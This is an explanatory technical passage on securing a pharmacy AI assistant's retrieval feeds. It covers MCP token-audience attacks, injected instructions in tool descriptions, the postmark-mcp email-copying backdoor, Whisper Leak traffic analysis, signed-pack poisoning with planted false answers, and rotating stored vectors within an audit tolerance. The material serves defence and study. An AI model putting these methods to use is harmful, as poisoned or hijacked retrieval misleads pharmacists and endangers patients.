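A domain can also change hands while every link to it stays the same. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought polyfill.io, a domain from which more than 100,000 websites loaded code. In June the security company Sansec reported that the domain was sending malware to some visitors. Funnull controlled the domain and was entitled to a certificate for it, so certificate checks would still have passed. A feed that follows an old link to an expired domain has the same problem.

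Certificate authorities make mistakes too. In September 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Fina attributed them to internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. But Windows trusted Fina, so anyone with one of the private keys who could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to software that used Windows' list of trusted authorities.

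Certificate Transparency exists to expose such errors. Authorities submit new certificates to public logs that can only grow, and each log returns a signed receipt, which the server presents along with its certificate. Domain owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs did include the Fina certificates, but Cloudflare's monitoring failed to flag them, and the company learned of them about eighteen months after the first was issued in February 2024.

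Chrome and Safari reject public certificates that lack log receipts, but the libraries that programs use to fetch feeds generally don't check for them. The pharmacy's assistant therefore depends on the regulator to watch the logs and on the certificate authority to revoke a bad certificate.

Withdrawal is unreliable, since many clients never check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. The industry's answer has been to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers agree the rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days in stages:

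| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes will limit how long a thief can use a stolen server key, and how long a former domain owner can use a certificate kept after the sale. They do not protect against the new owner, who can legitimately obtain a new certificate. They also require more frequent renewals, about eight a year at the 47-day limit. Every missed renewal breaks a feed, which tempts developers to turn off the certificate check.

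### Encryption that ends at an intermediary

Many sites use a content delivery network, which holds a certificate for the site's domain, decrypts each request, and either returns a stored copy or fetches the content from the publisher over a second connection. The client can't see how old the copy is or whether the second connection is encrypted. The client's certificate check succeeds regardless, because the publisher has authorised the network to answer for the domain.

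When the assistant reads snippets from a search company, it checks only that company's certificate, because it never connects to the publisher of the original page. The snippet may also come from a copy of the page that the search company fetched last week. If a detail such as a dose matters, the software can open the page itself, which at least confirms the domain and gets the publisher's current version.

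The hospital may have its own intermediary. Some organisations decrypt outgoing traffic at a firewall to look for malware, then encrypt it again with a certificate from an internal authority that their computers trust. If the hospital does this, the assistant authenticates the firewall and relies on it to check the regulator's certificate properly.

### How the client identifies itself

The server proves its identity in every connection of the kind described above, but the client normally doesn't. APIs that need to identify the client use one of three common methods, which differ most in what happens if the client connects to an impostor.

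| Method | What the client presents | What an impostor server gains |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A long-lived secret, sent with every request | The secret, which works until somebody cancels it |
| OAuth access token | A token that an authorization server issued for a limited time | The token, which works until it expires, wherever servers accept it |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate and a signature over this particular handshake | Nothing that it can reuse elsewhere |

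In mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client, and the client proves possession of its private key in the same way the server did. Rescorla's standard lets a server continue the connection and treat the client as unauthenticated if the client sends no certificate or an unacceptable one. An operator who wants to require client authentication therefore has to configure the server to refuse such clients.

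Authenticating the client does not make the data it receives more trustworthy. An hourly token from the European Medicines Agency identifies the hospital to the agency but does not affect whether the drug record is correct. An impostor server with a wrongly issued certificate could accept any client certificate and reply with false doses.

Mutual TLS helps protect the data itself when the manufacturer uploads its monthly pack to the hospital instead of waiting for the hospital to download it. The manufacturer's computer is then the client, and the hospital checks its credentials to stop a stranger from uploading a pack. An API key would work, but anybody who copied it could upload a forged leaflet. With mutual TLS, an attacker would have to steal a private key that never leaves the manufacturer's equipment, or break into the equipment.

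### Connectors and the servers behind them

The pharmacy reaches the regulator's API through a connector, so the assistant depends on a second server as well as the regulator's. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, tightened the protocol's authorization rules, which build on OAuth 2.1. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP client requests data on a user's behalf, and an authorization server interacts with the user and issues an access token for the MCP server. The user's password never reaches the connector. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes the tokens as short-lived and valid for one MCP server only.

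Restricting each token to one server is meant to prevent a particular attack. An MCP server specifies which authorization server clients should use, and a malicious MCP server could specify the regulator's authorization server. The pharmacist would log in on the regulator's genuine page, and the client would send the resulting token to the malicious server, which could use it to fetch data from the regulator in the hospital's name. In June 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to specify in each token request which server the token is for. The regulator's server can then reject tokens meant for other servers, provided that it checks which server each token is for.

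Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires clients to keep separate credentials for each authorization server and not to assume that one server will accept another's. WorkOS reports that the older system of clients registering themselves automatically with each authorization server is deprecated. In its replacement, a client publishes a description of itself at a web address, so its identity depends on control of that address's domain.

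These rules protect accounts and tokens, but they don't show that a server is trustworthy, and nobody generally vouches for that. A remote server's certificate authenticates its domain. The protocol's official registry confirms that a publisher controls the account or domain in a server's name, but leaves code review to others. Many MCP servers are small programs that users download and run on their own machines, where the client software starts them without any certificate.

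A server can also change after the hospital has approved it. Each server supplies a list of its tools with descriptions, which the host places in the prompt so that the model can choose a tool. The descriptions are therefore feed content too, and the server's operator can add an injected instruction to one long after approval. The caching rules in Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) also cover tool lists, and the client may receive a different list when the stored one expires. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), lists no longer vary from one connection to the next. This should make it easier to notice a server that treats one customer differently, although a dishonest operator can ignore the rule.

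The host can store a hash of every approved description and block a tool whose description changes until a person has reviewed the change. Scanners can help with that review. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) mentions tools that read the descriptions of configured MCP servers and look for signs of poisoning. But a description covers only what a tool is supposed to do, which may differ from what it does.

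In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that the developer of a package called postmark-mcp had changed its behaviour without needing to change its description. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, despite the shared name.

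Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate that some 300 organisations were affected is a guess, because it assumes that a fifth of those downloads were in real use. The developer later deleted the package from the public collection, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

TLS worked normally because the theft happened in the program at the client's end. The package could still connect to Postmark's genuine servers and check their certificate. A hash of the tool descriptions would probably have missed the theft too. Pinning the version would have helped, because the software would have kept running 1.0.15 until somebody had read the changes in 1.0.16. A hospital can pin a program that it runs itself, but not a remote server, whose operator may replace the code at any time. This is a good reason to write a small connector in-house for a feed as important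 as the regulator's.

### What an eavesdropper can still see

Encryption hides a record's contents, but it doesn't hide when the record was sent or, unless the sender adds padding, how long it is. Most language model services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the size of each encrypted record reveals roughly how long that piece of text is. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues that used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

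In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried a less ambitious attack that works on more services. They tested whether an observer could tell that a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question on this topic, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially available models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings. They then tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

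The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would have scored about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives this threshold as 98%, but only 12 models exceed 98% in its table of results.) Scores were lower for Google's and Amazon's models, where the best were between 71% and 84%.

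These scores come from a test in which almost half of the conversations were on the target topic. A real eavesdropper would look for something much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, the classifier could find 5–20% of the target conversations with a projected precision of 100%. When they set it to find half of them, the projected precision stayed at 100% for eight models and fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine.

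The sudden drop suggests how little data lies behind the perfect scores. A single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, or a fifth of the Quora set, is enough to produce a figure of 10.5%:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105

The numerator is the half of one target conversation that the classifier finds on average, and 10,000/2,340 is the expected number of false alarms among 10,000 others. If the test set was about this size, "100%" means no false alarms in a couple of thousand questions, and an eavesdropper watching millions of conversations could still get many. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes the precision figures as projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a real eavesdropper could also watch the same person for weeks.

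McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, using versions of GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked comparatively badly.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Tokens sent in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets sent at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The remaining scores overstate the danger to someone whose question is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, but its projected precision was only 2.3% when it had to find a tenth of the target conversations. This fits Microsoft's conclusion that, with padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk to its service, though Microsoft was judging its own fix.

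The researchers began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed their services in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds a field named "obfuscation" that contains random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this approach, and Mistral uses a similar field named "p". Other companies declined to act or never answered. All the results predate the fixes, so they don't describe the protected services or today's models.

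*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond those services. Using only sizes, directions and timings, a classifier was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models was answering. It was 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of request the user had made, where guessing would be right about 17% of the time. But the tests used small open models in a laboratory, and every recording belonged to one of the known categories. The request categories were also broad, such as summarising or writing code, so a correct guess reveals much less than the name of a drug would.

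### How far this applies to retrieval

Whisper Leak concerns the last step, when the model's answer streams back. It applies to the pharmacy if an outside company hosts the model, and Microsoft suggests turning streaming off as one precaution. The results don't carry over directly to the data that the assistant fetches, because an API reply or a web page arrives as a whole rather than token by token.

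Retrieval also reveals which domains the software contacts, because an observer can often read the domain name in the unencrypted lookup that precedes a connection or in the client's first TLS message. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents running on a user's own computer contact 70–140 domains for each question. They gave a language model the list of domains from one question, along with five example lists paired with their questions, and had it guess what the user had asked.

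GPT-4 graded the guesses from 0 to 1. In the main test of 20 questions, they averaged 0.77 for the user's purpose and 0.74 for the type of source, but only 0.52 for the actual subject. The paper's headline claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of a prompt's functional and domain knowledge refers to the first two grades, not to the share of questions the attacker worked out. The lists in this test came from an agent's own logs. The researchers captured real network traffic only for AutoGen, where the first two grades were 0.57 and 0.63, perhaps partly because advertisements and trackers cluttered the list.

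The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that neither the lookups nor the domain names in TLS are encrypted. An organisation can encrypt both and use a VPN, although the VPN operator can then see the domains instead. Jeong and colleagues also tried having the agent research decoy questions and limiting the range of sites it visits, which reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average with little loss of quality in the reports.

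The pharmacy's three feeds differ greatly in how much they reveal. Downloading the manufacturer's pack reveals almost nothing, because the hospital does it every month regardless of what the pharmacists ask. Later searches of the pack stay inside the hospital, as long as the embedding model also runs there and the hospital protects the stored vectors. A call to the regulator's API reveals that somebody looked something up, and perhaps the size of the record, but none of these studies tested whether the size is enough to identify the drug. Live search reveals the most if the assistant opens the pages it finds, since an observer can infer a good deal just from a visit to an HIV charity's site. If the assistant reads only the snippets, an observer on the network sees only a connection to the search company, but the company receives every query in full.

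## Signing the content itself

TLS protects data only in transit, so it can't show that a reply is unchanged after a delivery network caches it, a connector passes it on or the hospital stores it for a month. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) uses signatures to protect a message across a chain of separate connections. Software can also accidentally damage data between two connections, as Polli and Pardue note in *Digest Fields*.

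A digital signature on the content itself stays with every copy, so the hospital can check it when the file arrives or a year later, no matter how many computers have handled the file.

### Signing and checking a document

A signature covers exact bytes, but the same information can be encoded as different bytes. If one program writes a drug record with the name before the dose and another puts the dose first, the records mean the same thing but have different hashes, so a signature on one fails on the other. The signer and the receiver therefore agree on rules that convert every version of the record to the same bytes, called its canonical form, for instance by sorting the fields by name and removing the spaces between them. A PDF doesn't need such rules if everyone passes on the file unchanged.

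The rules for normalizing text before signing must not discard anything that affects its meaning. If they ignored spaces and line breaks in a plain-text dose table, an attacker could move a number into the column for children and the signature would still verify.

The signer hashes the canonical document, signs the hash, and sends the document with the signature and a key identifier. The receiver puts the document it receives into canonical form, hashes it, and verifies the signature.

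The receiver must take the public key for this check from its own list of trusted keys. Otherwise, an attacker could quickly create a new key pair, sign a forged leaflet and enclose the public key, and the signature would verify. Backman and colleagues therefore leave it to the receiver to check that a key is appropriate for the message. In the pharmacy, the list should also record what each key may sign, or one manufacturer could issue leaflets for another's drugs.

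If somebody steals a private key, its owner has to revoke it, and every receiver has to learn of this from a notice that the thief can't forge or suppress. A leaflet signed with the stolen key last year may still be genuine, but its date proves little, because the thief can write any date. The manufacturer can sign its genuine documents again with a new key, or have an independent timestamping service countersign each document when it is issued.

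A simpler failure is not checking the signature at all. As with certificate checks, a developer may switch off verification and forget to turn it back on. Tests with correctly signed documents will still pass, so Backman and colleagues recommend also testing with invalid signatures.

### Proving that a passage belongs to a signed collection

If the manufacturer signs one hash of its whole pack, the hospital needs the whole pack to check anything in it, but the assistant uses only a few passages at a time. With a Merkle tree, the hospital can check a single passage against a signature on the whole pack.

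For eight passages, the publisher hashes each passage to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs to get h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78. It hashes those four values in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes these two together to get a single value called the root, and signs only the root.

To prove that passage 3 belongs to the collection, the store supplies the passage and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The checker calculates:

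- h3 = H(passage 3)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, the passage is in the collection exactly as the publisher hashed it. Any change to the passage would change h3 and every value calculated from it, so the result would no longer match.

Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof. A collection of a million passages needs 20 hashes per proof, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes, while a list of all million hashes would take up 32 megabytes. The Certificate Transparency logs use the same structure, with different prefixes for entries and pairs of hashes, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

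A membership proof doesn't show that the store returned everything relevant. A tampered index could return the passage on normal doses and leave out the one on kidney disease, and the proof for the returned passage would still be valid.

The manufacturer's PDFs also pose a practical difficulty, because the passages don't exist until the hospital's software cuts them. The manufacturer could publish the passages itself and sign their root. Otherwise, the hospital can verify the PDF, split it into passages, and sign its own root. That root would reveal later changes to the stored passages, but any mistakes the software made when extracting the text would be signed too.

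### Signatures on web replies

Backman and colleagues wrote RFC 9421, the IETF standard for signing messages in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and APIs use. The signer chooses which parts of a message to sign, because intermediaries may legitimately reorder the header fields or add new ones. The receiver rebuilds the signed parts in canonical form and verifies the signature. This check doesn't detect changes to the rest of the message, so software should trust only the signed parts.

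The server puts a hash of the message body in a header field called Content-Digest, which Polli and Pardue define in RFC 9530, and then signs that field instead of the body itself. The receiver has to verify the signature and also compare the hash with the body it received. If it skips the comparison, an attacker can change the dose in the body without altering the field or the signature. Without a signature, the digest detects only accidental changes. A related field, Repr-Digest, contains a hash of the complete document, which is useful when a program downloads a large file in several parts.

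A signed reply can also be the answer to a different question. Suppose the regulator's API signs a reply that reads "no interactions found", and an intermediary returns it when the assistant asks about another pair of drugs. The reply is authentic and unchanged, but it is wrong for that question. RFC 9421 lets the server sign parts of the request, such as the requested address, along with the reply. The client can also ask the server to include a new random number in the signature. An attacker with an old reply can't produce that signature. A legitimate cache can't either, so every such request has to go back to the source.

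So far, the most active work on the standard concerns requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft, describes how crawlers and other bots can sign their requests so that websites can identify them. According to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a working group adopted the draft in September 2026, Cloudflare already verifies these signatures, and a growing number of major crawlers use them. Signed requests help publishers decide which bots to admit, but they don't help a bot's owner tell whether a page is authentic, because the publisher's reply can still be unsigned.

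### Signatures on mail

Content signatures are much more common in email because of a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). As *KeyForge* (2019) describes it, the sender's mail server signs the message and its headers and adds the location of the public key. The receiving server looks up the key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. DKIM needs no certificate authority because only someone who controls a domain's DNS records can publish a key there.

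DKIM has weaknesses that matter to an assistant that reads a mailbox. A mailing list that adds a footer to a message invalidates the signature, so a failed check is weak evidence of an attack. A valid signature doesn't show that the visible sender is genuine, since an attacker can sign with its own domain and put the manufacturer's address in the "From" line. A companion standard, DMARC, compares the visible sender's domain with the domain that DKIM or another check has authenticated. An attacker who writes from its own legitimate-looking domain can still pass every check.

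Estimates of how many domains use DKIM are rough. *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment* found it on 28.1% of the million domains in Alexa's ranking of popular sites, and 2.9% of those had misconfigured it. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026*, a vendor's scan of about 5.5 million domains, found it on 22.7%. The scans covered different domains, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. Scanners can also miss keys because part of a key's DNS address, the selector, appears only in the headers of actual mail, as *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) explains.

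The share of messages that are signed is probably much higher than the share of domains that sign, because large senders have little choice. According to TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*, Outlook.com has required a valid DKIM signature since May 2025 from anyone who sends it more than 5,000 messages a day.

An attacker can also get a reputable mail service to sign one malicious message and then send copies of it to thousands of people. The signature remains valid because DKIM doesn't bind the message to its intended mailbox. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) proposes that each system that forwards a message add a signature over the sending and receiving addresses. A system that alters the message would also record how to undo the change, so the receiver could still check the original signature. The proposal was still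 a draft in November 2026.

### Content Credentials and proofs for unsigned pages

Content Credentials are signed records that accompany a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard for them. A record contains a hash of the file and statements about who made it, which tools they used and how it was edited. The signer's certificate shows who vouches for the statements, but the statements may be false. Anyone can also strip the record from a file, so a missing record does not show whether the file is authentic.

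So far, the standard is used mostly in cameras, image editors and AI image generators. It also covers PDFs, so the manufacturer could attach a record to each leaflet. Recent versions also define a method for plain text, which encodes the record in invisible Unicode characters. This method suits language model feeds poorly, because a sensible filter removes invisible characters to stop attackers from hiding instructions in them. A passage cut from a longer text also wouldn't match the hash. The hospital would therefore have to check the credentials on the original file before ingestion.

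Most websites don't sign the content they serve. A recording of a TLS connection doesn't prove what the server sent, because the client holds the same session keys and could have forged the records. TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol that researchers at Cornell published in 2020, get around this by adding a verifier to the connection. The client and the verifier each hold only a share of the secret that authenticates the records, so neither can forge a reply alone. Before the client learns the rest of the secret, it commits to the reply it received. It can then prove to the verifier what the server sent, revealing all of the reply or only part of it. The server needs no changes because its side of the exchange is an ordinary TLS connection.

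A hospital that fetches a page itself gains little from this, as it has already authenticated the server. The proof is more useful when a supplier fetched the page on the hospital's behalf, or when the hospital must show an auditor what a website contained. Anyone who relies on the proof later must trust that the verifier didn't collude with the client. The joint computation also makes connections much slower, so the method is impractical for most live searches.

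| Scheme | What it binds together | Use by sources |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures with Content-Digest | A signer's key, chosen parts of one web message and a hash of its body | Growing for crawlers' requests; publishers have to opt in for replies |
| DKIM | A mail domain, the body of a message and selected headers | Roughly a quarter of domains in scans, and probably most bulk mail |
| C2PA Content Credentials | A certificate holder, a file and statements about its history | Mainly images and video; early for text |
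| TLSNotary and DECO | A web domain and what its server sent in one connection | Nothing needed from the source; specialised use by clients |

### Old content with a valid signature

All of these signatures remain mathematically valid after the content is out of date. In a rollback attack, somebody who controls the download site gives the hospital the manufacturer's May pack in August, without any warnings added in June. In a replay attack, somebody captures a signed message and sends it again. A freeze attack is harder to notice, because the attacker only withholds new versions and the hospital keeps using the last one it received.

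A sequence number prevents rollback if the publisher raises it with each version and the receiver refuses anything lower than the number it already has. It doesn't reveal a freeze, since the receiver never sees a higher number. An expiry date reveals a freeze, but only when the date arrives. If the October pack expires on 5 November and the next pack is due on 1 November, an attacker can hide the November pack for four days at most. An urgent correction issued on 3 October could stay hidden for more than a month. A shorter expiry would reduce that time, but then a late pack from the manufacturer would leave every hospital with no valid pack.

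The Update Framework (TUF), which security researchers designed for software updates, avoids this trade-off by separating the files from the announcement of what is current. It uses four kinds of signed metadata:

- The root metadata list the keys for every role and how many of them must sign.
- The targets metadata list each file with its length and hash.
- The snapshot metadata record which versions of the targets metadata belong together, so that an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
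- The timestamp metadata identify the latest snapshot and expire quickly, often within a day.

A client fetches the timestamp first and works back to the files, checking signatures, expiry dates and version numbers on the way. With a daily timestamp, an attacker could hide the urgent correction for only about a day, even if the pack was valid for five weeks.

The separate roles also limit the damage from a stolen key. The publisher needs the timestamp key every day, so it has to stay on a connected server, where a thief might reach it. A thief with only that key could hide an update from clients but couldn't sign a false leaflet, because that requires the targets key, which the publisher keeps offline. To replace a root key, the publisher signs the new root metadata with both the old and new keys so that existing clients can trust the change.

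### An experiment with signed knowledge packs

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested how much such checks achieve for a RAG system. They ran all of it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, with no network access. The system received its documents in "knowledge packs" containing the passages, their vector index and a signed manifest of SHA-256 hashes. The main pack held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, but they have released their code and data.

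Computing the vectors for the pack took 28.8 minutes on the device, while verifying the signature and hashes took 4.4 milliseconds, nearly 400,000 times less. A publisher can therefore build packs on a large computer, and even a very small one can check them.

The researchers compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted and checked the hashes. The layered one, modelled partly on TUF, accepted a signature only from the key named in the manifest, and only if nobody had revoked that key. It also required a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future and a matching embedding model.

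| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key, with the current key named in the manifest | Accepted | Rejected |
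| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with a modified passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed pack with false passages | Accepted | Accepted |

Signature and hash checks alone accepted six of the nine attack packs, but the layered verifier rejected all nine. Its extra checks added about 0.02 milliseconds.

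The test with a misnamed key came from a mistake in the researchers' first layered verifier, which tried every trusted key on the signature but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest. A thief with the revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key, and get the pack accepted, because each check worked as intended but applied to a different key. The researchers found the flaw during review, corrected it and repeated all the tests.

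Nine rejected packs don't show that the verifier is secure in general. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that an attacker couldn't reset the stored sequence number, that the list of revoked keys reached the device safely, and that the device activated the same bytes it had verified. Expiry also depends on the device's clock, which an attacker might be able to set back.

For the last row of the table, the researchers chose 30 questions that their language model had answered correctly from the clean pack. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and gave a false answer. They added these passages to the pack and signed it with the publisher's current key. Both verifiers correctly accepted the pack because it met every condition they were designed to check.

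Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 of the questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. In a pharmacy, the difference between a refusal and a false dose matters because a refusal sends the pharmacist to another source and a false dose may not. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 passed all three further checks on retrieval and on the answers. Those checks measured only whether the passages matched the questions closely and supported the answers, and the planted passages did both.

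The fall from 30 to 0 overstates the effect, because the perfect starting score came from how the researchers chose the questions. The same model answered 75 of 100 answerable questions correctly in the main experiment. The model was also small, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compressed to fit the device. A stronger one might have detected the conflict with genuine passages or refused more often. Thirty questions are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the researchers didn't measure whether answers to other questions also changed.

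The planted passages also made up a large share of the pack, with 150 added to 950. That would make them easier for a curator to spot, but it probably wasn't why the attack worked. The model was given only three passages per question, and on average 2.9 of them were planted. Zou and colleagues similarly filled most of the places in the prompt by planting five texts per question among millions. Both verifiers accepted the pack, a result that depends less on the model or the numbers than the others do. No signature scheme could have rejected the pack, because the publisher's own key had signed the false passages.

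### Signing the manufacturer's monthly pack

The manufacturer can adopt the layered checks with little effort. It would list the hash of every file, the sequence number, the expiry date and the key in its manifest, and publish a short signed statement each day identifying the latest version. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend that a manifest for RAG also record the embedding model, how the publisher split the documents into passages, and where each document came from. They found no standard that combines all of this, so the manufacturer and its hospitals would have to agree on a format.

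With these checks, an attacker who compromised the download site or delivery network could still block the pack, but could no longer alter it or substitute an old one. The checks would not stop an attacker inside the company. If somebody takes over an editor's account and changes a dose before the release, the company will sign the false leaflet. Requiring two people to sign protects against one stolen key, but it won't catch the false dose if neither of them reads the changes.

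Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to make sure the content is sound before signing it. The hospital's software can also compare the new pack with last month's verified one and list every passage that differs. A pharmacist can then review changes to doses, contraindications and intervals before the assistant uses them. An altered digit is easier to notice in a list of changes than in a 30-page leaflet. For important drugs, the pharmacist can compare the new figure with the regulator's record.

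The comparison has to use the text, because a signed vector need not match the passage it is stored with. Comparing versions is impossible for the first pack, which has no predecessor, and after a large revision there may be more changes than anyone can read carefully. If a false dose does get through, the signed manifest at least lets the hospital prove which version the manufacturer issued, and lets every other hospital check whether it has the same one.

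## Protecting stored passages and their vectors

When the assistant searches the hospital's store, the index compares the question with the stored vectors and doesn't use the text of the passages. Anyone who can change the vectors can therefore change which leaflet the model reads without altering its text, and every hash and signature on the text will still verify. The vectors also need protection from theft, because software can often reconstruct a short text from its vector.

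### From the downloaded file to the index

The downloader verifies the signature on the manufacturer's pack and saves each PDF exactly as it arrived, along with its hash. The hospital's programs produce all later data from this snapshot, so they should be able to read it but not overwrite it.

The program that splits the text should store each passage with the snapshot's hash, the position in the document and the program's own version number, so that anyone can rerun the program and compare the results. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, also recommend recording the embedding model's exact revision and settings, including the truncation length. A model with a limit of 128 tokens truncates longer passages, so a warning in the last sentence of such a passage does not affect whether a search finds it.

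Vector databases usually compress the vectors. A vector of 1,024 numbers takes up 4,096 bytes at 32 bits per number. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of, for example, 256 levels and stores only the level, which reduces the vector to 1,024 bytes. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short sections and replaces each section with the index of the most similar entry in a codebook, a list of typical sections. With eight numbers per section and 256 entries per codebook, the vector shrinks to 128 bytes. The database then searches the stored codes.

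| Step | What it stores | Who needs to write | Effect of an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Original file and its hash | Downloader | The file no longer matches the signed hash |
| Splitting | Passages and their positions | Splitting program | The model reads altered text |
| Embedding | Vectors | Embedding program | Searches return the wrong passages |
| Compression and indexing | Codes, and the lists or links that speed up searches | Database | Searches return the wrong passages, even if the original vectors are intact |

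The assistant needs only read access. If a small system uses one account for everything because it is convenient, an attacker who takes over the assistant can also rewrite the index.

Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and the FAISS library. The database products offer logins and encrypted connections, but he found no built-in check in any of the seven on whether a vector is genuine or has changed since it was stored. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes a "Black-Hole Attack" that has a high success rate with few injected vectors and no knowledge of what users will ask.

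### How an altered vector misdirects a search

In the two-number example from the start, the question on maximum dose had the vector (0.8, 0.6). The dosing passage scored 0.96 and the passage on storage temperature scored 0. If an insider overwrites the storage passage's vector with (0.8, 0.6), that passage scores 1 and ranks first. The model then receives accurate text about storage temperature, and may decline to answer or give a dose from its training data.

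The insider could also work for the manufacturer. Computing vectors is slow on small devices, so publishers often ship them with the text. The publisher's signature then covers both, but it doesn't show that the vectors represent the text.

An auditor can recompute each vector from its passage and compare it with the stored one. The two seldom match exactly, even without tampering. Computers round after every addition, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the processor and with how many texts it handles at once. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured differences of up to about 0.00001 in a single number of the vector. With a faster 8-bit method, the differences reached 0.03 because the other texts in the batch affected the rounding. Auditors therefore accept a vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is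 at least some threshold τ, so an attacker can alter a vector undetected if the similarity stays at or above τ.

### The margin law

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis derived how much room that is. Take a question q for which the search ranks the right passage g first, and let c be the closest wrong passage. The angles between the question and the two passages are:

θ_g = arccos(q · g)

θ_c = arccos(q · c)

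The question's margin m is the difference θ_c − θ_g, or how much further away the wrong passage is.

A threshold of τ accepts any vector within an angle α = arccos τ of the honest one. The attacker's best move is to rotate c straight towards q by α, which reduces its angle to θ_c − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ_c. No other permitted change brings it closer. The wrong passage comes first if θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as m < α. The share of questions an attacker can hijack is therefore:

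HR(τ) = (questions with m < arccos τ) / (all questions for which the right passage ranks first)

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.999 lets an attacker rotate a stored vector by up to 2.56 degrees (arccos 0.999) and still pass the audit. Suppose the right passage lies 30 degrees from the question and the closest wrong one lies 31.5 degrees away. Rotating the wrong passage's vector 2.56 degrees toward the question brings it to 28.94 degrees, so it ranks first. If the wrong passage had started at 34 degrees, the same rotation would have brought it only to 31.44 degrees, and the right passage would still have ranked first.

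An attacker who can also alter the right passage's vector could win the second case too by rotating it away to 32.56 degrees. This doubles the exposed range to margins below 5.12 degrees. The published figures assume that the attacker moves only one vector, so they understate the exposure when both can be moved.

The hospital can calculate its own exposure from honest vectors and a log of past questions, without attacking anything.

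### How many questions a tolerance exposes

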